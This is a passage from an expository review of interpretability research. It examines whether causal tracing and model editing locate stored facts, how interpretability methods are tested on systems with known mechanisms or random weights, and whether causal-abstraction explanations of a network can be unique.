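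The objection applies mostly to tests of consequences. An edit that changes Robert Millikan's profession along with Pierre Curie's, or that makes a model repeat itself endlessly, has failed under any theory of belief. Slocum and colleagues avoid part of the problem by writing several paragraphs about the imagined world before they implant anything. If gravity follows an inverse cube law in that world, the description can specify whether the Earth's year has a different length. This makes the intended consequences explicit, but someone has to work them out for every fact.

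## Whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored

After causal tracing led Meng and colleagues to the middle MLP layers, they used ROME to rewrite the weights of one such layer, and the model gave the new answer. They took this as evidence that those layers store the fact.

Researchers still make this inference. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) credits Meng and colleagues with proving that models store facts in modules that can be edited locally. *Moir* (2026), which introduces an editing method, uses tracing to choose which layers to edit and interprets a concentrated trace as "highly localized factual storage".

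If a successful edit shows where a fact is stored, edits should work better at the layer where tracing locates the fact than at other layers. Meng and colleagues compared layers, but they averaged both edit success and tracing effects over all their facts. These averages can agree even if tracing doesn't predict which layer is best for editing a particular fact. Suppose tracing locates 60 facts at layer 6 and 40 at layer 18, and edits succeed on 99% of all 100 facts at layer 6 and 96% at layer 18. Layer 6 scores higher on both measures, but if the 40 facts traced to layer 18 are also easier to edit at layer 6, tracing picked the wrong layer for editing them.

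### One fact at a time

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing for each fact separately. They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact statements that the model completed correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit.

They calculated two scores for each fact at each layer they tested. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns when the experimenter restores five neighbouring MLP layers. The rewrite score measures how far an edit raises the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

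$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new})-p_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1-p_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}$$

An edit that raises the new answer from 20% to 90% scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the two scores was −0.13, so edits to that layer were slightly less successful on the facts that tracing located there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

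They also fitted a regression in which each layer ℓ has its own baseline α and its own slope β. *T* is the tracing effect for fact *i*:

$$\text{rewrite score}_{i,\ell}=\alpha_\ell+\beta_\ell\,T_{i,\ell}+\text{error}$$

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures are less dramatic than they look, because ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. This left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects how badly edits did at the last layer. Success on paraphrases varied more, but the tracing effect still explained little. The choice of layer accounted for 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%.

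The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for the zsRE questions, and when the researchers located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts with tracing effects concentrated in a few layers, to address the possibility that facts are spread so widely that every layer stores a part of each. For these facts, the tracing effect raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%.

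### Four other editing tasks

Replacing a fact might be the wrong editing task to compare with tracing results, so Hase and colleagues devised four others. The table illustrates them with the paper's example, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". Its last column gives the largest increase in explained variance in rewrite scores from including the tracing effect, across four editing methods.

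| Task | Aim of the edit | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the usual task) | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise garbles the name | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more likely while noise garbles the name | 3.2 points |

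Fact Forcing showed the clearest relation to tracing. It differs from Fact Amplification only in its noisy input, so the noise must account for this relation. Fact Forcing and tracing both measure how well a change at some layer can repair a run in which the model can't recognise the subject.

Even this relation was weak and appeared mainly with fine-tuning. With ROME, the tracing effect added only 0.3 points. An experimenter would still have gotten better results by ignoring the trace and always editing an early-to-middle layer. Fact Forcing also has little practical use, since people have little reason to make a model recall facts about garbled names.

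The result for Fact Erasure is more surprising, because removing a fact would seem to require knowing where it is. But an edit succeeds in this task if it makes "Spain" less likely, which it can do without removing anything.

### Storing, carrying and overriding

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have contributed. In an invented example, the MLP at layer 5 adds 5 to the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Paris", and the MLP at layer 10 adds nothing. The residual stream after layer 10 still contains the 5, so restoring that stream in a noisy run brings back "Seattle". If an experimenter then edits layer 10 so that its MLP adds −8, the model answers "Paris" by a margin of 3.

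Before the edit, the weights at layer 5 stored the fact, while the state after layer 10 only carried it. The edit overrides the fact at layer 10 but leaves it in place at layer 5. ROME suits this kind of override because it searches for a value that makes the model output the new answer, whatever the other layers contribute.

An example from Benz and colleagues fits this explanation, though it covers only one prompt. Unedited GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and "South" becomes the leading candidate at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" already led at layer 24. Editing layer 7, which tracing had picked, gave similar results. If the edit had replaced the old fact within the model's usual process of recall, the new answer should have emerged at a similar depth to the old one.

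Hase and colleagues note that their own hypothesis is hard to square with the fact that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap later found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes the hypothesis more plausible.

Edits succeed at many layers, which supports Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. But if a fact can be written into any of a dozen layers, a successful edit to one of them doesn't show that the fact was stored there before.

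Tracing can still be right about what it measures. Hase and colleagues think it gives real information about which states contain a fact during a run, and they credit it with revealing the role of the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They argue that finding where information flows and finding where to change it are different problems. If so, a successful edit can't confirm what tracing found.

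### Edits at random places

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether edits at random places in a model work as well as edits at the places a localisation method picks. They studied truthfulness, not a stored fact, in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of an early Llama model.

Earlier researchers had trained a probe on each of this model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones. They then added a fixed direction to the output of each of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, which made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this with 16 random sets of 16 heads, and the random heads did much worse.

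That looks like good evidence that the picked heads are special. But the same activations determined both which heads to pick and which direction to add, so a head with a poor probe was also likely to get a poor edit. To compare locations fairly, Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at each one. They trained it on pairs of true and false answers, and in each layer it added this vector to the residual stream:

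$$(a\cdot o)\sum_{h\in S}W_h\,b_h$$

Here *o* contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, *S* is the set of chosen heads, and *W*ₕ is the matrix through which head *h* writes to the stream. Training finds the directions *b*ₕ and the value of *a*, which sets the strength of the edit.

With the 16 picked heads, the edit worked about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. It often worked just as well with 16 random heads. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the unrestricted fine-tuning, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

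The other 19 heads fell short, so location did make some difference. The edits are also not entirely local, because only the directions *b*ₕ are restricted to the chosen heads. An edit that writes through one head can still depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in its layer. And truthfulness is a much broader behaviour than recalling where the Space Needle is. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that an edit can work as well as possible at a place that isn't special.

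### Two diffusion models

More recent evidence comes from masked diffusion language models. These models fill in a row of blanks over several steps, and every position can draw on the text on both sides. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in LLaDA and Dream and again found the strongest effects in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token.

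They then moved a four-layer editing window through each model and compared edit success with the tracing effect at each depth. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, tracing effects fell after the early-to-middle layers, but edits worked over a much wider range of layers. Tracing error is unlikely to explain this, because two other ways of locating the fact, a gradient estimate and zeroing MLP outputs, each had a rank correlation of 0.98 with tracing in Dream.

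The high correlation for LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues. Like Meng and colleagues, Park and Jo compared averages across layers, and they used different facts for tracing and editing. Neighbouring windows also share most of their layers, so two smooth curves that both peak early will correlate strongly.

In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, tracing effects peaked at the first token of the subject's name, but edits succeeded on 91% of facts at the last token and 62% at the first. Park and Jo now choose where to edit by trying different layers. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) likewise describes the tracing step as computationally demanding and hard to justify, given the results of Hase and colleagues.

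### Swapping weights instead of activations

Activation patching is poorly suited to finding where a fact is stored because the experimenter can't tell whether a component is retrieving new information or passing on what it received, as Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. In their alternative, the experimenter takes two copies of a model, one of which has learned some extra facts, and moves weights rather than activations from that copy into the other.

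Researchers fine-tuned four models on invented facts, such as which actors star together in a made-up film. They then ran each model on prompts, using the fine-tuned weights at some token positions and the original weights at the rest. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them only at the remaining positions restored almost none.

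For some models and sentences, one of the two places was enough, just as either of Hochman and colleagues' two paths could be enough. In Gemma and Llama models, much of what was needed at the last token was in the final quarter of the network, in the MLP layers and the matrices that write attention outputs to the stream. But the models learned these facts in fine-tuning, and facts from their original training may be stored elsewhere.

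Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, swapped the weights of single neurons and attention heads. They studied how models follow instructions, such as an instruction to answer in capital letters, using pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. For each instruction they found a direction in the residual stream that marks its presence. If *F* measures how closely a model's state matches that direction, the score for component *c* is

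$$E(c)=\frac{F(\text{base with tuned } c)-F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned})-F(\text{base})}$$

This has the same form as the recovery score in activation patching, but the input stays the same throughout.

On the capital-letters task in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, activation patching mostly selected attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly selected neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. When Sun and colleagues searched for the neurons that feed into those heads, they found many that weight patching had also selected. The heads therefore seem to collect and route a signal that the neurons' weights help to create.

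Transplanting weights gives better evidence about storage than a successful edit does, because training produced the transplanted weights and nobody optimised them to pass the test. But the method detects only differences between the two models, so it would miss anything the base model already does equally well. Sun and colleagues also swapped only part of each attention head's weights, which may make heads look less important. They used six types of instruction for which they could find a reliable direction, and nobody yet knows whether facts follow the same pattern.

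### Evidence for storage

Wang and Veitch point out that a successful edit proves only that editing that location can change the behaviour. A much stricter standard would require proof that the location is unique, or at least necessary. They see no useful sense in which a behaviour is localised at a place where edits work no better than at a random one. A fair test would therefore compare the best edit at the proposed location with the best edits at random locations of the same size, separately for each fact.

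Transplanting and removing weights would test more directly whether they store a fact. If they do, moving them into a matching model that lacks the fact should supply it, provided the rest of that model can use them. Reversing the changes that training made to those weights should remove the fact however the prompt is worded, and light retraining shouldn't easily restore it. If the model holds several copies of the fact, the experimenter would have to remove them all.

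Where an edit is made may matter more under this stricter standard. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that tracing tends to pick components that extract a fact from the residual stream rather than those that look it up. If an edit blocks only the extraction, the fact is still in the stream, and other components might still extract it.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested how much location matters by choosing in advance where a model would store certain facts. Using another localisation method as the reference would have shown only whether the two methods agreed. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Each group had its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, and training on text about that group could change only those weights.

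Current unlearning methods stopped these models from revealing the details, but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the information. When the researchers restricted a simple gradient method to the right weights, it erased the details thoroughly and resisted the attacks. Location therefore matters for removing a fact, even if it matters little for overriding one. But the weights in this experiment were scattered at random, and ordinary training may store facts differently. The experiment also doesn't show that tracing could find the right weights in a model where nobody had chosen them beforehand.

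## Trials on systems whose workings are already known

Boglioni and colleagues could tell that unlearning methods were changing the wrong weights only because they had chosen beforehand where the model would store the facts. Nobody has that knowledge about an ordinary language model, so researchers usually judge a method there by whether its results look sensible or agree with those of another method that can't be checked either.

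Researchers can test a method on a system whose workings are already known and compare the results with those workings. They can also try it on a system with nothing to find, such as a network with random weights, and check whether it still produces apparent findings.

### A chip that runs video games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Visual6502 group had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulator was accurate enough to run old video games and gave the state of every transistor at every moment.

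Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or changes numbers held in small stores called registers. Its arithmetic unit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would produce this description.

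Their three "behaviours" were Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and had no working joystick, so the chip only started each one up. For the lesions, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the game still drew its first frame:

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
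| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

None of the 186 transistors that matter for only a single game can have been put in the chip for Donkey Kong, because the Apple I, which used the same processor, was on sale years before the game existed. But if an animal needed a certain cell for one behaviour and no other, a neuroscientist might well name the cell after the behaviour, and by that reasoning the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor.

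Each transistor belongs to some small, general function such as adding two bits. Suppose Donkey Kong, while starting up, adds two numbers that produce a carry in the fourth bit, and the other games don't. The transistor that passes on this carry will look specific to Donkey Kong until someone tests a fourth game or runs Pitfall for longer. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and another that only Space Invaders needs would form a double dissociation, even though neither game has its own module.

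The type of lesion may have added to the damage. A transistor that is stuck on stops carrying information and also sends a constant signal that may be wrong, much as zero ablation can in a language model. Some of the 1,560 total failures could come from that signal.

### What the other analyses returned

Jonas and Kording also treated each switch from off to on as if it were a nerve impulse. A few transistors seemed tuned to the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, but none of the five they show has any direct role in setting brightness. When they averaged activity over regions of the chip, as a brain scan does, they found different rhythms in different regions. These by-products of the computation looked a lot like brain rhythms.

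An algorithm that sorts cells by their connections found several "types" of transistor around three of the registers. These reflected real differences in wiring, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

Granger causality tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another signal's future. Applied to five regions of the chip, it found some real links and some false ones. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of the chip's arithmetic. However, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

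The most sophisticated analysis summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors as six patterns over time. Some of these patterns closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. This finding is correct, and would be publishable if it were about a brain, but it explains very little about how the chip computes. Most of the study's results are similar, in that their main fault is being far less complete than the description that engineering students learn. More data wouldn't have helped, because Jonas and Kording already had all of it.

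### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording acknowledge the objection that a brain isn't a microprocessor. A small team designed the 6502 in a few years, whereas brains evolved. A typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and brains are slower but do much more in parallel. Still, they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain. This seems a fair challenge, but it doesn't show that the methods work equally badly there.

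Trained networks also lack the separate levels of design that engineers build into a chip. The chip is so fragile that a single lesion at any of 44% of places stops all three games. Removing one attention head from a language model usually has little effect, so the chip is a poor test of how well a method works on systems with backups and self-repair.

A better objection is that starting a video game is a hopelessly broad behaviour.

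Jonas and Kording note that their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. Researchers who study language models can come close to this with two prompts that differ in one name. The study therefore casts more doubt on lesions scored on broad benchmarks than on activation patching on a narrow task.

*Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, is more pessimistic. It notes that neuroscientists have known for nearly a decade that their tools can fail on circuits of modest complexity, and still use them mainly because they have nothing better. It also cites results showing that fully understanding a circuit can take a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Those results concern the worst case, though, and a trained network may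 be easier to understand.

### Programs compiled into weights

Testing on a transformer whose algorithm is known avoids most of the argument about chips. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that turns readable code, written in a small language called RASP, into transformer weights. The programmer therefore knows which attention head or MLP layer carries out each step. *Tracr* proposes using such models to test interpretability tools, but concedes that nobody will probably ever compile a full language model this way.

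Compiled transformers are also very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features are in superposition (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024, *InterpBench*). A method could do well on them by exploiting these properties and then fail on a trained network.

Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary-looking transformers to contain a chosen circuit. They started from a technique that assigns each step of a program to a part of the network. During training, the technique copies a step's value from the program's run on one input into its run on another. It does the same with the matching part of the network, then penalises any difference between the program's output and the network's. However, it does not test the parts of the network with no assigned step.

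Suppose the program computes 3*x* + 2, and the part of the network assigned to the multiplication holds 3*x*. Two unassigned parts hold *x* and −*x*, and the network adds all three parts and the 2. The unassigned parts cancel, so the network always gives the right answer and passes every test on the assigned part. But when *x* = 1, copying only the first unassigned part from a run with *x* = 2 changes the output from 5 to 6, so the supposed circuit is incomplete.

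The remedy is a second penalty. If *N* is the network, *u* an unassigned part, *b* and *s* two inputs, and *y*_b the correct answer for *b*, then

$$\text{strictness loss}=\sum_{b,s}\mathcal{L}\big(y_b,\;N_{u\leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

where the arrow means that *u* takes the value it has on *s*. The loss is small only if such swaps leave the answer alone. Gupta and colleagues trained each of their 16 main models until it passed every test of both kinds on held-out data. The full collection has 86 models, 85 of them based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the circuit for Mary and John.

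Even in these models, which components appear to matter depends on the type of ablation. With mean ablation, only components in the circuit affected the output, but with zero ablation some others did too. Gupta and colleagues say this could mean that the circuits aren't entirely correct or that zero ablation is unreliable. Their training method allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant, which zero ablation would remove.

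### Which methods found the planted circuits

On the 16 models, Gupta and colleagues compared five ways of finding a circuit. They scored each by the chance that it ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. ACDC, which tests connections one by one, did best overall. Its lead was statistically significant over every method except EAP-IG, the version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps. Plain edge attribution patching did poorly.

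That fits poorly with the comparison by Syed and colleagues, which mostly favoured plain edge attribution patching over ACDC. The circuits they used as a standard had been worked out by hand and may have been wrong. But the models with planted circuits were trained to perfection, which left them with very small gradients, and this could handicap edge attribution patching because it relies on gradients.

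Gupta and colleagues describe their models as a minimum standard, because they argue that a method that fails on them won't give faithful results on a large model. This is doubtful, since the models' small gradients might cause a method to fail on them even if it works elsewhere. Success doesn't guarantee much either, because the models are tiny and each does only one thing.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, included one more model of this kind, with six layers and a planted circuit for the task with Mary and John. For the real language models in the benchmark, nobody knows the true circuit, so they measured faithfulness instead. If *m* is the logit difference, *N* the full model, ∅ the model with everything ablated, and *C*ₖ the circuit a method proposes when it may keep a share *k* of the connections, then

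$$f(C_k)=\frac{m(C_k)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{gap}=\int_0^1\lvert 1-f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

A gap of 0 means that the circuit behaves like the full model at every size. All the scores in this table are for the same task:

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | Gap in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Gap in Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
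| Edge attribution patching, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching, altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

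Surprisingly, patching every connection and measuring its exact effect (bottom row) did worse than random scores on the planted circuit, although it gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts because the method is so slow, and that the effect of patching one connection can be a poor guide to the effect of patching many at once.

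They rate EAP-IG with averaging over inputs as the best method across all the tasks and models. On the planted circuit, it only ties with information flow routes, a method that never intervenes on the model. On this evidence, a method's faithfulness score does not reliably show whether it found the right connections. However, this result comes from one small model, and the random scores came out at 0.44 instead of 0.5, so a difference of a few hundredths in that column probably means little.

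### A carry that wasn't there

The benchmark's other half tests methods that look for a particular variable inside a model. Here Mueller and colleagues don't have a known mechanism to check against, so they use a hypothesis about how the model works. For example, a model might add 17 and 25 the way children learn to, by adding the last digits and carrying a one. If a direction in the model's activations stores the carry, copying in its value from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32.

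The experiment seemed to work in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B when the pairs of sums differed only in the carry, but the patch had probably just copied the tens digit of the answer, which always changed with the carry in those pairs. The experiment failed completely with random pairs, so the models may not represent a carry at all.

Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to make the swap succeed, generally did best on the other variables. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the raw numbers in the activation vector.

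*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports new entries from a shared task later in 2025. One team dropped connections whose effect changed sign from one sample of prompts to another, and another combined the scores of several methods. Both reached a gap of about 0.02 in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, compared with 0.03 for the EAP-IG variant that averages over inputs. A third team's method also reached 0.02 in GPT-2 small, but its gap was 0.57 in Qwen2.5 on the same task. None of the new methods has a score on the planted circuit, so they may be better at finding faithful circuits but no better at finding true ones.

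Another entry extended distributed alignment search with nonlinear functions. The method's success at isolating a city's country in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough search can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have, and call for more controls.

### The dead salmon

The opposite kind of trial is named after a dead salmon. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put the salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found statistically significant responses in parts of its brain because it did not correct for the number of places tested. A scan covers thousands of places, and if an experimenter tests 10,000 of them at the usual 5% threshold, about 500 will pass by chance.

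*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing:

| Method | Result in a random network | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, which mark the important parts of an input | Maps can still look plausible | Attribution |
| Probes | Recover information with high accuracy | Prediction |
| Sparse autoencoders | Some features look interpretable | Reconstruction |
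| Circuit discovery | Several incompatible explanations in toy networks | Causal |
| Causal abstraction, which matches a network to an algorithm | Can find a match | Causal |

The two causal cases come from earlier studies, by Méloux and colleagues on toy networks and by Sutter and colleagues on causal abstraction. The paper's own experiments use only correlation and probing. The paper also discusses self-repair and the misleading directions found by Makelov and colleagues, but these are mostly problems in trained networks. Of these, the closest to a dead salmon is a direction that had a stronger effect after Makelov and colleagues gave an MLP layer random weights, though the rest of that model was still trained.

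### Four ways to go wrong

The paper separates four problems that people often lump together as fragility:

- **Estimation error.** The result would change with another sample of prompts or another random seed, or the analysis lacks a correction for multiple tests.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A search for a small circuit will return one whether or not a small circuit can account for the behaviour.
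- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** A probe shows that the activations contain some information, and the researcher reports that the network computes it.

The salmon study had only the first of the four problems, which ordinary statistics can deal with. Random networks help a good deal with the last. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of the four because neither statistics nor random networks can remove it.

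### Random networks as a comparison

To test a finding, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the whole analysis on *B* copies of the network with random weights. The *p*-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 copies does as well as the trained model, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 copies are enough to pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

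The paper tried this with 100 random copies on three probing tasks. Probes on every layer of BERT distinguished positive from negative film reviews much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. A random network still passes on a lot of information about its input words, and the words alone reveal much of the answer. So where a layer did not significantly beat the random copies, the probe gives no good evidence that training put the information there, though the layer may still contain it.

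The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M. It resembles the one result that held up in all 17 models that Wu and colleagues audited. The word vectors accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did clearly better than the random ones at that point, so the model does add something, but far less than a comparison with guessing suggests.

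Other comparisons are narrower. Randomising a single block, for example, tests whether that block matters. Keeping the word vectors while randomising everything after them, as in the Pythia experiment, separates what the model computes from what is already in the word vectors.

The paper also wants researchers to report more about each explanation:

1. The behaviour and the inputs it covers, the questions it should answer, the forms it could have taken, and the measure of error.
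2. How badly the best explanation still fits.
3. Whether the evidence picks out one explanation, and if it doesn't, the whole set that fits.
4. How much the result varies with seeds, data and choices of analysis.
5. How it compares with random networks or other suitable controls.
6. Whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic.

It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them. The extra work is modest, since many of the controls need no retraining.

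Causal experiments can use the same comparison. Vig and colleagues repeated their pronoun experiment on a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. This shows that training produced the behaviour, but it doesn't test whether they singled out the right heads.

A fully random network is often too easy a comparison for circuits. It can't do the task, so its logit difference is close to zero, and a faithfulness score that divides by that difference means very little. A harder test keeps the trained model and randomises the explanation instead, as Wang and Veitch did with random sets of attention heads.

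## Whether a causal explanation of a network can be unique

Even if a circuit outperforms every random alternative, other circuits may fit the evidence equally well. To decide whether two explanations of a network conflict, researchers need a definition of a correct explanation, which the theory of causal abstraction provides.

### When a program explains a network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that the weights and activation functions of any neural network are, in one sense, already a complete causal explanation of its outputs, but nobody learns much from reading them. The theory of causal abstraction defines when a short, readable program is a faithful simplification of those details.

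Each variable in the program, such as a subtotal it computes on the way to its answer, has its own group of neurons. The groups don't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none. A rule for each group translates its activations into a value of the variable. The program explains the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the program's answer as the matching change to the neurons has on the network's answer.

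Nobody can try every possible change, so researchers test a sample of them with interchange interventions, the form of activation patching that Geiger's group developed. Each trial copies the variable's value from a source input *s* into a run on a base input *b*, in both the program and the network. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of *n* trials in which the two answers agree:

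$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{\text{swap}}(b_i,s_i)=A_{\text{swap}}(b_i,s_i)\big]$$

Here *N* is the network, *A* is the program, and the bracket counts as 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise.

This test can distinguish between models. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied it to two models that had to judge how one sentence relates logically to another, using sentences with phrases like "not every" and "does not". A BERT-based model got 88% of these judgements right, and an older type of network got 46%. The BERT model partly matched a tree-shaped program that solves the task by comparing the sentences phrase by phrase, while the older network showed no such structure.

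### Three programs for one addition

A perfect score doesn't guarantee that the program is the only one that fits. Suppose an invented network copies three numbers into three neurons and then adds all three in a single step. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 6, 9. Three programs make different claims about which numbers the network adds first:

| Program | Neurons matched to its subtotal | Program's answer after the swap | Network's answer |
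|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the first two, then the third | First and second | 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 | 13 |
| Adds the last two, then the first | Second and third | 1 + 6 + 9 = 16 | 16 |
| Adds the first and third, then the second | First and third | 4 + 2 + 9 = 15 | 15 |

All three programs score 100% on every pair of inputs. Each meets the definition of a correct abstraction, yet the network never computes a subtotal. An experimenter who tested only the first program would probably report that the network does compute one.

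Whether the evidence picks out one explanation of a network is a problem of identifiability. Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes their work as showing that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit several parts of the network's activation space. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers studying language models can arrive at several distinct circuits for one behaviour, depending on how they carry out the analysis.

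### Seven circuits in four neurons

Circuits can be ambiguous in a more troublesome way than the three additions. Suppose another invented network has to say whether exactly one of two switches is on. It has four hidden neurons, and it answers yes if their activations add up to at least 2:

| Switches on | "Only the first" | "Only the second" | "At least one" | "Not both" | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
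| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

An experimenter keeps the first two neurons and replaces each of the other two with its mean, ¾. The total is then 2.5 when the correct answer is yes and 1.5 when it is no, so the first two neurons are enough. If the experimenter instead keeps the last two neurons and replaces each of the first two with its mean, ¼, the totals are the same, so this pair is also enough.

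The network therefore has two perfectly faithful circuits with no neuron in common. One fits the program "only the first, or only the second", and the other fits "at least one, and not both". Of the 15 ways to choose one or more of the four neurons, seven give the right answer on every input: these two pairs, all four sets of three, and the full set. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't give a unique explanation, because the two pairs are the same size.

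The behaviour is also overdetermined, meaning that each of two pathways is sufficient to produce it. Any three of the four neurons are enough, so ablating one neuron at a time never changes an answer. An experimenter who ablated only single neurons would find no cause, even though the four together produce all of the behaviour. The experimenter has to ablate at least one neuron from each pair to break the network. Self-repair in language models causes a milder form of this problem.

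Sutter and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Aaron Mueller that describes the general difficulty. Tests based on what would have happened without a component can miss real causes. It is also possible for A to affect B, and B to affect C, without A affecting C.

Swaps reveal more than ablations here. When the "only the first" neuron is swapped between inputs, the network's output matches the first program's in 13 of the 16 pairs (81%). The mismatches occur when only the first switch is on and the swap turns the neuron off, because the other pathway keeps the answer at yes. Swapping the "at least one" neuron to test the second program gives a match in 14 of the 16 pairs (88%). Neither program describes the whole network, and the mismatches show which pathway each one leaves out.

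### Maps that do the work themselves

So far, each variable has had its own neurons. If a network spreads a variable over many neurons, the experimenter needs a reversible map φ that turns a layer's state into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. The experimenter swaps those coordinates and converts the result back. If *h*ₛ and *h*_b are the states on the source and base inputs, and φ_V gives the coordinates for the variable, the altered state is

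$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi_V(h_s),\;\phi_{\text{rest}}(h_b)\big)$$

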